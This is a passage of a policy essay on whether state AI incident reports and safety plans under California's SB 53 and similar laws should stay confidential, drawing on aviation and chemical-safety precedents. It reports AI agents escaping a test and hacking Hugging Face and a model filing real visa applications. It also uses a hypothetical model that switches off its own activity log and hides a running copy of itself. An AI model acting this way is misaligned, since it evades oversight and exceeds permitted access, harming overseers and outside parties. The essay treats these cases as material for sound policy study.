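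Limited staff is a better reason for asking for summaries than for not seeking access to full documents. The California Legislature's floor analysis estimated that Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year to receive summaries, review incidents and write its annual reports. Officials without technical training might get little from a long protocol, but a right to read documents on request takes no staff time until someone uses it. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' laws, which weakens the argument that the states could not afford more reviewers. Concerns from Illinois's emergency agency, among other bodies, led to the later amendments. The agency might have worried about its workload or about having to guard full audit reports, and the second would be a worry about disclosure.

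Worries about disclosure are therefore the best available explanation for the change in Illinois, but the evidence is one news report and the fact that two changes were made at the same time. An email from a lobbyist or an agency lawyer asking for the new redaction clause would be much stronger evidence. In California, these worries clearly affected what companies had to publish, but any effect on what officials may read is a guess. New York would probably have ended up with the same text without any worry about leaks.

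### Did confidentiality let states ask for more?

Promising confidentiality may also have let states collect more information. Neither of New York's 2025 texts required regular reports about models that a company uses internally. The requirement to give the state summaries of the risks from such use came from California, where lawmakers made the summaries confidential when they stopped requiring companies to publish the information. Anthropic supported the California bill, SB 53, and told legislators that companies would "even confidentially disclose summaries" of these risks. A similar duty to publish might have faced stronger opposition.

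Under New York's June 2025 bill, the Attorney General could have read the three paragraphs on monitoring that Merrowby blacked out of its published plan. But Merrowby would not have had to file an April summary, so the state might never have received its account of M4 switching off part of an activity log. The enacted law gives officials a chance to learn about the logging episodes but no routine way to check them against the company's full plan.

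The June bill might have required Merrowby to report the episodes separately, because it defined a reportable incident more broadly. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft of model weights, and the critical failure of a technical control. An event could qualify without hurting anyone if it was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's legislature had limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, and New York then adopted California's definition. This narrower definition may keep more information from the states than the loss of access to protocols does. Worries about disclosure don't explain the narrower definition well, because incident reports can be very short.

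### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's request

The narrower definition mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems without triggering SB 53's reporting rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those escapes did not trigger the rules either.

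New York's June 2025 bill would have been more likely to cover the break-in, since the barrier around the models had clearly failed. Officials would still have had to decide whether the failure was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In California, Wiener similarly said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

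On August 21 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major AI developer to ask California to change it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents fairly narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

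This counts against the idea that developers always resist wider rules for fear of exposure. But OpenAI made the request after the break-in became public, and the proposal Constantin describes would not let officials read unredacted documents. A duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell the state anything, so Merrowby could watch M4 closely and keep what it learned private. Cal OES would receive more confidential information only if developers also had to report what they found. Even then, the proposed definition would probably not cover M4's logging episodes, which affected no outside company.

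If the amendment did require reports, they could be more sensitive than the ones SB 53 now requires. A full account of the Hugging Face break-in might explain how the models got past another company's defenses. The existing exemption would cover the whole report, including the victim's secrets. But when California officials decide whether to share an incident report, the law directs them to consider "cybersecurity of a frontier developer", and a victim such as Hugging Face may not be one. If it isn't, they would have to consider its weaknesses under trade secrets or public safety instead.

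OpenAI published its request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. The change had apparently not become law by November, since the state was still recommending new legislation to widen incident reporting.

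## What does secrecy gain, and what does the public lose by it?

Secrecy probably gets the states fuller reports and keeps some useful details from attackers. But the best evidence that confidentiality increases reporting comes from pilots and air traffic controllers, not from companies with a legal duty to report. The public loses most of its ability to check what officials do with the reports, and California's first annual report, due in January 2027, will restore very little of it. In a filing like Merrowby's, only a few passages contain dangerous or valuable details, so a state could publish much of the rest at little risk.

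### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy mainly argue that companies will tell officials more if nobody else can read it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, where only government agencies would see sensitive technical specifications. The group expects confidentiality to encourage reports. Arnold and Llerena also want firm assurances of confidentiality for companies that report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, warns that companies may report too little if they fear exposing their intellectual property.

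The California Legislature and the business groups that opposed SB 53 both worried about attackers. Secrecy helps most when few people know about a weakness and engineers will soon fix it, as with the gap in Merrowby's monitoring.

Developers also want to protect their investments, and protecting them can benefit safety as well as profits. If publication ruined Merrowby's costly virus test, the company would have less reason to build another.

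### The case for openness

Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If an analyst at Cal OES took no action after reading that M4 had switched off part of its activity log, no voter, journalist or judge would know that she had made a decision. Even Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the August 2026 hearing, could not tell whether any company was complying with SB 53.

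People at risk may also need a warning. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The break-in was public, which gave them a reason to look. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have done so unless the agency had passed on a warning.

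*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that governments and companies can deal with AI harms more easily if everyone works from the same facts. It describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a defense official in charge of designing a reporting process.

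Researchers and lawmakers want evidence about how AI systems fail. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. Companies' disclosures are also incomplete. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a dataset from the research organization Transluce moved the earliest known activity by misbehaving agents back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025.

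California's lawmakers accepted part of this argument. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they called "public-facing information sharing" a key instrument for increasing transparency, but they limited it mostly to documents that companies write for publication.

The recent disclosures are weak evidence that companies will publish enough without a law, because Hugging Face and the State Department were outsiders who could have disclosed the incidents themselves. Nobody outside Merrowby would notice that M4 had switched off part of its own log, so the company would have much less reason to publish first. Secrecy therefore matters most for incidents inside a company, which the public is least likely to hear about in any other way.

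### Does confidentiality bring more reports?

The usual model for confidential reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

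The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting program in 1975 and offered limited protection from penalties. It soon concluded that pilots would be more willing to report to an organization that could not suspend their licenses, and in 1976 the space agency NASA began handling the reports. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report to ask questions, and then they remove the identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within 10 days can also usually avoid a penalty.

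NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s, about 20 times as many. Confidentiality was not the only reason, because air traffic also grew, filing became easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programs. Protection from penalties also gave pilots a selfish reason to file. But the program could hardly have grown so much if pilots had thought NASA was exposing them.

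NASA keeps the reporters' identities secret but publishes much of what they write, in a searchable public database and a monthly safety bulletin. The system is therefore good evidence for hiding names, but only weak evidence for hiding anything else. Serious aviation accidents, including fatal crashes, get even less secrecy, and less than California gives its most serious AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates these accidents, names the airline, and publishes its evidence and conclusions.

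Denmark is a closer comparison because it made reporting compulsory. Danish air traffic controllers used to report few of their mistakes, partly because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports. A 2001 law required them to report, made the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment for what they reported. It also penalized anyone who failed to report or who broke the confidentiality. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, records that Denmark's air traffic control service went from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law.

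Growth in air traffic does not easily explain such a sudden jump. But Denmark introduced confidentiality, protection against punishment, and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, so nobody can say how many of the extra reports each one produced. The total also does not show how many of the new reports were important.

| Reporting scheme | Is reporting compulsory? | Does a report protect the reporter from penalties? | What the public can read |
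|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | Usually, for honest mistakes | Many reports, without identities |
| Danish air traffic control after 2001 | Yes | Usually | Summaries and statistics |
| US toxic chemical releases | Yes | No | Each plant's figures, by name |
| AI incidents in California | Yes | No | An anonymized annual report |

Confidentiality affects voluntary and compulsory reporting differently. A pilot who fears exposure can choose not to report, so NASA would see the effect in the number of reports. Merrowby must by law report a critical safety incident, but it can write a few vague sentences instead of a detailed account, or decide that a borderline event does not qualify. A state that counted only filings would miss most of this effect.

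A pilot also risks a career, while a company risks bad publicity, lawsuits and fines. SB 53 keeps Merrowby's report from the press, but it does not stop the Attorney General from seeking a fine or a victim's lawyers from demanding the report in court. California has copied the aviation schemes' confidentiality but not their protection from penalties. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. A state would have to limit that protection carefully so that a reckless company could not escape a fine by confessing first.

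The US program for toxic chemical releases shows that mandatory reporting can continue even when the results are made public. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the figures for each named plant. Companies kept filing, and reported releases fell by more than 40 percent in about a decade. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) found that air monitors did not always confirm the large drops that companies reported. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had statistical patterns that suggested inaccuracy. Publicity may have led some companies to cut their releases and others to misreport them. Misreporting would be harder to detect in a narrative about M4 than in a chemical measurement.

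Secrecy does not guarantee complete reporting either. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital staff had not reported 86 percent of the harmful events it studied to their hospitals' own incident systems, often because they did not realize that the events were reportable. AI companies face the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that, in California, an event that has not yet harmed anyone may be reportable only if it meets the law's clause on deception. A broader and clearer definition of a reportable event might bring the states more reports than any promise of secrecy.

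### What can an anonymized annual report tell the public?

The California Legislature's act requires Cal OES to produce an annual report, from January 1, 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's official list of reports due to the Legislature gives a deadline for it every January 1 through 2038, in the entry *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what covered employees have reported.

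Neither of these covers internal-use risk summaries. Merrowby described M4's logging episodes only in its April 2027 summary, so they would not appear in any annual report unless someone also reported them as an incident or an employee told the Attorney General.

The first report may contain no incidents from companies, since Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Nearly every case examined in *Deviant Machines* also appears to fall outside California's definition. A count of zero could mean that 2026 was safe by the law's standard, that companies failed to report, or that the definition leaves out most of what worries people. Cal OES could make that count more useful by also publishing how many reports it received, how many it rejected and why.

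Suppose that things are busier in 2027. Merrowby reports that M4 hid a running copy of itself for two days in May, and one other company reports a different incident. Five developers are large enough to be plausible candidates. If Cal OES publishes only the total, two, a reader can form 10 possible pairs of companies. Each added detail makes it easier to identify Merrowby:

| What Cal OES publishes about the incident | Invented public information that a reader could use | Developers that still fit |
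|---|---|---|
| It happened at a frontier developer | None | 5 |
| It involved a model that the developer used internally | Two of the five have no unreleased model | 3 |
| The model could work unattended for days | One of the three forbids this | 2 |
| It happened in May | Only Merrowby suspended such work in May | 1 |

The first column contains no company names, and a competitor would already have most of the information in the second. Even the total alone could reveal which two companies had filed, if the other three developers truthfully told reporters that they had filed nothing. SB 53 doesn't forbid such statements, and a company with a clean record has a good reason to make one.

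Cal OES could avoid this by publishing less. Statistical agencies often hide small counts, and Cal OES could likewise report that it had reviewed "fewer than five" incidents. A lawmaker would then not know whether there had been one or four, and would learn nothing about their causes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that, in general, a rare combination of categories can identify the reporter if the categories are too fine, but methods that hide rare combinations also hide the information.

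Even an exact total of two incidents would be little evidence of whether AI was becoming safer. If incidents occurred independently at a constant average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none by chance, and about one in seven would have four or more. A fall from four incidents to zero could therefore look like a great success even though nothing had improved.

Larger numbers would help with both problems. If companies also reported near misses and the average rose to 60 a year, most years would fall between about 45 and 75 by chance, so a rise to 120 would be a clear warning. Cal OES could also publish totals for several causes without pointing to one company. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and *Deviant Machines* argues that a good system needs to count contained failures as well as those that got out. The wider incident reporting that California's Governor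 recommended in November could therefore make the annual report more useful without changing its secrecy rules.

Reports from New York and Illinois will add information, but they will not triple it, because Merrowby would file the same incident in all three states. If each state then reported two incidents, a reader could not tell whether there had been two or six. The agencies could prevent this by giving each incident a shared code or publishing a joint report.

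Anonymity causes much of this difficulty, and it does less good here than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but Cal OES has only a handful of companies among which to hide a developer. A legislature could instead have the agency name the developer, describe the harm and the repair in general terms, and withhold the technical method. The public would then learn much more about Merrowby's incident, and an attacker would learn almost nothing new. Merrowby would dislike the publicity and might write a vaguer report as a result.

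### Chemical accidents in a reading room

Congress faced a similar choice in 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 plants that held dangerous chemicals had to file risk management plans with the EPA. Each plan described a worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had intended to put the full plans online. Environmental groups wanted residents to be able to read them and press companies to use safer chemicals. The FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people.

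The EPA dropped its plan to post the worst-case data, but anyone could still request the database under the federal Freedom of Information Act and post it. Congress blocked this in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The Act also ordered the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefit of public access and then write permanent rules.

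The rules, issued in August 2000, created at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show photo identification and sign in can read the worst-case data for up to 10 plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as for plants in the area where they live or work. They may take notes but not photocopies. People can also ask whether an accident could affect a particular address, but they aren't told which plant poses the danger. The law gave qualified researchers separate access, though they may not pass on the restricted data, and it required most plants to hold a public meeting about their risks.

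This compromise fits the threat well. A person can still look up the plant near a school, but ranking every plant in the country by possible deaths would take many visits, each of them recorded. The compromise also hinders honest readers, since a resident may live hours from a reading room and a national reporter can study only a few plants a month.

AI safety reports would need a different design, because most of their danger does not come from combining many reports. In one visit, an attacker could memorize the location of Merrowby's monitoring gap, and a competitor could memorize a one-paragraph outline of Merrowby's training method. Supervised reading would not protect either passage. The passage about the activity log is safe enough for supervised reading, but it is probably also safe enough to publish.

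The address lookup may be more useful to copy. Suppose a hospital uses one of Merrowby's released models. The hospital could ask the state whether any unresolved incident affected that model, and get a yes or no with advice on what to do. This would warn the hospital without requiring Merrowby to reveal how the failure worked. The state would still have to check the hospital's identity and keep the answers general, or an attacker could use the service to find weak models.

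### Texas after the explosion at West

The Texas case shows what can happen when a state keeps a whole class of safety records secret. On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and damaged homes, schools and a nursing home.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to give state and local officials an annual inventory of dangerous chemicals on their property. After the explosion, journalists used these inventories to find other places in Texas that stored ammonium nitrate. In May 2014 the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the inventories held by the state health department were confidential under a Texas homeland security law, because the information could help someone make an explosive weapon.

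Abbott said that residents could still drive around, find the companies and ask them what they stored. State law required a company to answer. But a resident must suspect a particular building before asking about it, and a researcher who wants to compare thousands of sites cannot ask at every one. Firefighters and emergency planners kept their access to the inventories.

Ammonium nitrate has been used in bombs, including the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so the concern about weapons was real. But the Texas ruling guarded against a small risk that an inventory would help a thief by withholding information from people who lived near a dangerous site without knowing it. Texas could have published the type of hazard and its general distance from homes, and withheld the exact quantity and the building where a company stored the chemical.

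Public access to the information had not prevented the disaster either. The company had reported holding up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, and people could request its inventory before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board nevertheless found that the volunteer firefighters did not understand how easily the material could explode in a fire. The inventory alone did not explain that danger, and nobody had used it to issue a warning. An AI report posted on a state website could fail in the same way if only specialists understood it.

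### Designs for AI safety reports

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals from US states, the EU, governments and industry, and finds that they commonly have developers publish a safety framework, often in redacted form. The table shows how four ways of opening up the states' confidential files would apply to Merrowby's April summary.

| Design | What outsiders could learn | Main weakness |
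|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Almost everything except the training method, after the monitoring gap is closed | The warning arrives late |
| Public summary | That M4 works unattended and twice switched off part of its log | The author may leave out bad news |
| Vetted researcher access | Researchers' conclusions from the full document | Few experts are both qualified and independent |
| Independent check on redactions | Whether the company had good reason to remove each passage | It adds nothing that the company never wrote down |

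The best date for delayed release depends on the passage. If the state released the description of Merrowby's monitoring gap 90 days after the repair, the company would be protected while secrecy mattered. The training method may need to stay secret for several years. A legislature should also set a final release date for ordinary security flaws, because otherwise Merrowby could keep an embarrassing passage secret by never finishing the repair. An agency could extend that date if the flaw still threatened other companies.

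A public summary could come out much sooner. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers base public disclosures on the confidential summaries they already file and redact the sensitive parts. Merrowby has two pages to edit, so this would take little work. The paper concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems too optimistic for a company about to raise money or release a model. Cal OES could instead write the summary itself and check the wording against the full filing, although its staff would need the technical skill.

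Vetted researchers could see patterns that no single company or short summary reveals, such as three developers using monitoring software with the same blind spot. They would need rules against copying files, and someone would have to review their articles for secrets before publication. The state would also have to check for conflicts of interest, which are common in a small field. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, have since moved, one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. Such moves do not discredit anyone's research, but Merrowby would object to giving its files to someone who might soon join a competitor.

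California would probably need new legislation to let researchers see the summaries and to ensure that showing them to one person does not waive the exemption that lets the state withhold them from everyone else.

Another weakness is that the company usually decides alone what to hide. In the Waymo case, the California agency left the company to defend its redactions in court unopposed. An independent auditor could check the redactions. It could read Merrowby's unredacted text and publish a short verdict, for example that two redactions protected security and a third only hid something embarrassing. The Illinois audits will cover redactions, but the company edits the copy the state receives. The check would be stronger if the auditor could send its verdict directly to the state.

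California is building some of the institutions it would need for independent review of confidential filings. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Neither law by itself gives these auditors access to Merrowby's confidential filings. The governor's November recommendations would also make independent oversight mandatory, and the legislature could have the auditors review redactions.

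In the November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for testing and assessing AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. They also say that how incident reports are sorted by urgency is one of the early choices that will shape the law for years. Their priority is for officials to receive good evidence and be able to verify it, which is compatible with confidential filing. But they also hope that California's experience will guide Congress and other governments, which would need to know how the law worked in practice. California would therefore have to publish more than a count of incidents.

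In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He also values it for holding developers to the safety commitments they publish. That works only if someone can compare a company's promises with its conduct. If Merrowby's published framework promises weekly checks of M4's logs, and only its confidential summary reveals that engineers skipped them, the public can't tell that the company broke its promise.

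The most practical arrangement for Merrowby's April summary would be to publish it promptly and have an independent auditor check what it left out. The public would learn in the spring that M4 had switched off part of its log, and the auditor would confirm that the missing passages described a valuable method and an open security gap. The state could release the account of the gap after it was repaired. Merrowby might still write less than it would under complete secrecy, so the state should also list questions that every summary must answer, because a company takes a much greater risk by answering a direct question falsely than by leaving out a fact nobody asked about.
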